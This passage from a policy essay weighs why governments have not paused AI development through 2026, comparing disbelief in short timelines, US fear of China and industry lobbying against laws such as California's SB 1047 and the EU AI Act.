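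It fits 2026 less well. Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and his Treasury secretary thinks that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. The administration clearly expects AI to be extremely powerful before long, though the new official name is weak evidence of this because Trump applies "Super Intelligence" to existing AI.

Trump seems to doubt that AI is dangerous. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. He has therefore rejected the second premise of the argument for a pause, that AI's makers won't be able to keep it safe in time, more clearly than the first. A shorter forecast will not persuade someone who thinks the technology is safe, and it may make him hurry.

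### Do they believe it and fear their rivals?

A second explanation is that governments accept that powerful AI is near and fear losing the race to build it. The title of the 2025 action plan, Trump's and Bessent's statements and the export controls all support this. So does the timing of the turn toward competition, which became obvious in Paris just after DeepSeek's success. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the United States introduced new restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit, so friendlier relations have not ended the competition.

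But Trump had a good opportunity to address the fear of China when he met Xi three times between May and November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi was asking for coordination on safety, though not for a slowdown. If Trump had wanted to pause and only China had held him back, he would presumably have asked for a mutual limit, or at least for experts to study how each country could check on the other. Instead he offered a hotline. He may have thought that nobody could verify a limit, but he has mostly said that he doesn't want one.

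Fear of rivals also can't explain why the countries that signed the leaders' call didn't ask for a pause, since none of them has a lead to lose. They may have thought it pointless to ask for something Washington and Beijing would refuse. They also wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, so some of them may worry more about missing out on AI than about its moving too fast.

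### Has the industry stopped them?

The evidence for industry pressure is strongest where lawmakers came close to passing a law. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and the law that replaced it required much less of them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's planned rules for general models with self-regulation, after French and German AI start-ups lobbied against the rules. The attempt failed but probably weakened the final rules. In August 2025, investors and executives launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict AI laws. One of its backers was Greg Brockman, who with his wife also gave $25 million that year to a group that supports Trump. A year later, he signed the accord for OpenAI.

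These facts don't prove that the money changed Trump's policy, which he had good political reasons to prefer anyway. Industry pressure is also a poor explanation for his refusal to slow AI down in September 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said it should slow down. But the industry was divided. Huang, the one Trump telephoned, opposed the slowdown, and his company sells chips to almost everyone in the race.

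Even the companies that want to slow down have not asked for a pause. They asked for outside evaluators, common standards and help with coordination, and the accord provided some of the first two. Between 2023 and 2026, governments obtained only those promises that companies were willing to sign. That may be the industry's greatest influence on policy, and it requires no lobbying, because a government that relies on voluntary agreements can never get more than the least willing company will accept.

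The explanations can all be partly true, but they apply to different governments. Industry pressure best explains why California and the EU settled for milder rules than some of their lawmakers wanted. Fear of China and doubts about the danger together best explain the American refusal since 2025. Disbelief in short timelines mattered most in 2023 and is now the least important obstacle in Washington. Advocates who spend their time there trying to prove that AI is near may be telling the administration something it already believes and treats as a reason to go faster.
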